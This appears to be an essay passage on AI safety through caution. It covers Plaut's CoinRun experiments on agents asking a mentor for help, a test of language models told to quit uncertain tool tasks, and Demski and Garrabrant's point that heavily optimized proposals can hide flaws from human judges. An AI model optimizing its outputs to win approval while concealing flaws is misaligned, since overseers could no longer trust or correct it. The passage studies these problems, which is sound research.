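Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, argues that AI systems should expect unfamiliar situations, detect them, and then ask for help or do something safe. No amount of training removes the need for this, because some situations are ambiguous. A robot that learned to make coffee on an empty counter cannot know whether it is acceptable to break a vase that someone later puts there.

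Detecting unfamiliarity has proved difficult even in a simple video game. Plaut's group used CoinRun, in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end, and the agent collected it about 95% of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent jumped past it and ran to the right-hand wall. They then let the agent hand control to a more competent mentor. Two simple rules worked best: the agent asked for help either when it had no strongly preferred action or at random moments. Asking at random helps because an agent that is still playing after a long time is probably lost. Several sophisticated detectors did no better than giving the mentor a random share of the levels. Plaut points out that the random rule works only because running to the wall does no harm, so it would be useless if the first mistake were fatal.

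Researchers tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that involved tools, with and without an instruction to quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. On scales from 0 to 3, the instruction raised the average safety score by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The experiment didn't include a warning that left out quitting, so the instruction might have worked just by reminding the models about safety. Quitting is also more dangerous for a system that runs a power grid than for an assistant halfway through an email.

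Plaut's theoretical results make these assumptions explicit. In one, an agent with a mentor comes to perform nearly as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often, even when some mistakes are irreparable. In another, the agent has no mentor but can always choose a safe fallback worth exactly zero. It explores situations close to familiar ones and abstains in very unfamiliar ones. Both proofs assume that the agent can measure how unfamiliar a situation is.

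If every option is unfamiliar, the second result no longer applies, because no fallback is known to be safe. The first can still apply, but it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as its mentor. Anyone can tell the robot not to break the vase, but the owner of a copied mind may know no better than the steward whether deleting it is murder, and a thousand other people would mostly disagree with one another about it.

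Optimization can also cause a helper's judgement to fail. Demski and Garrabrant note that people couldn't be trusted to spot the flaws in proposals that a system had optimized heavily to look good to them. A steward could instead show its helper a few options picked at random from the reasonable ones, rather than those most likely to win approval. This restraint would make the helper harder to mislead, but it wouldn't add to what the helper knows about copied minds.

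The anaesthesiologists who asked the Pope about patients on ventilators did roughly what Plaut recommends, but the Pope referred the question back to their profession. Until someone answered it, doctors still had to decide whether to keep each patient on the ventilator.
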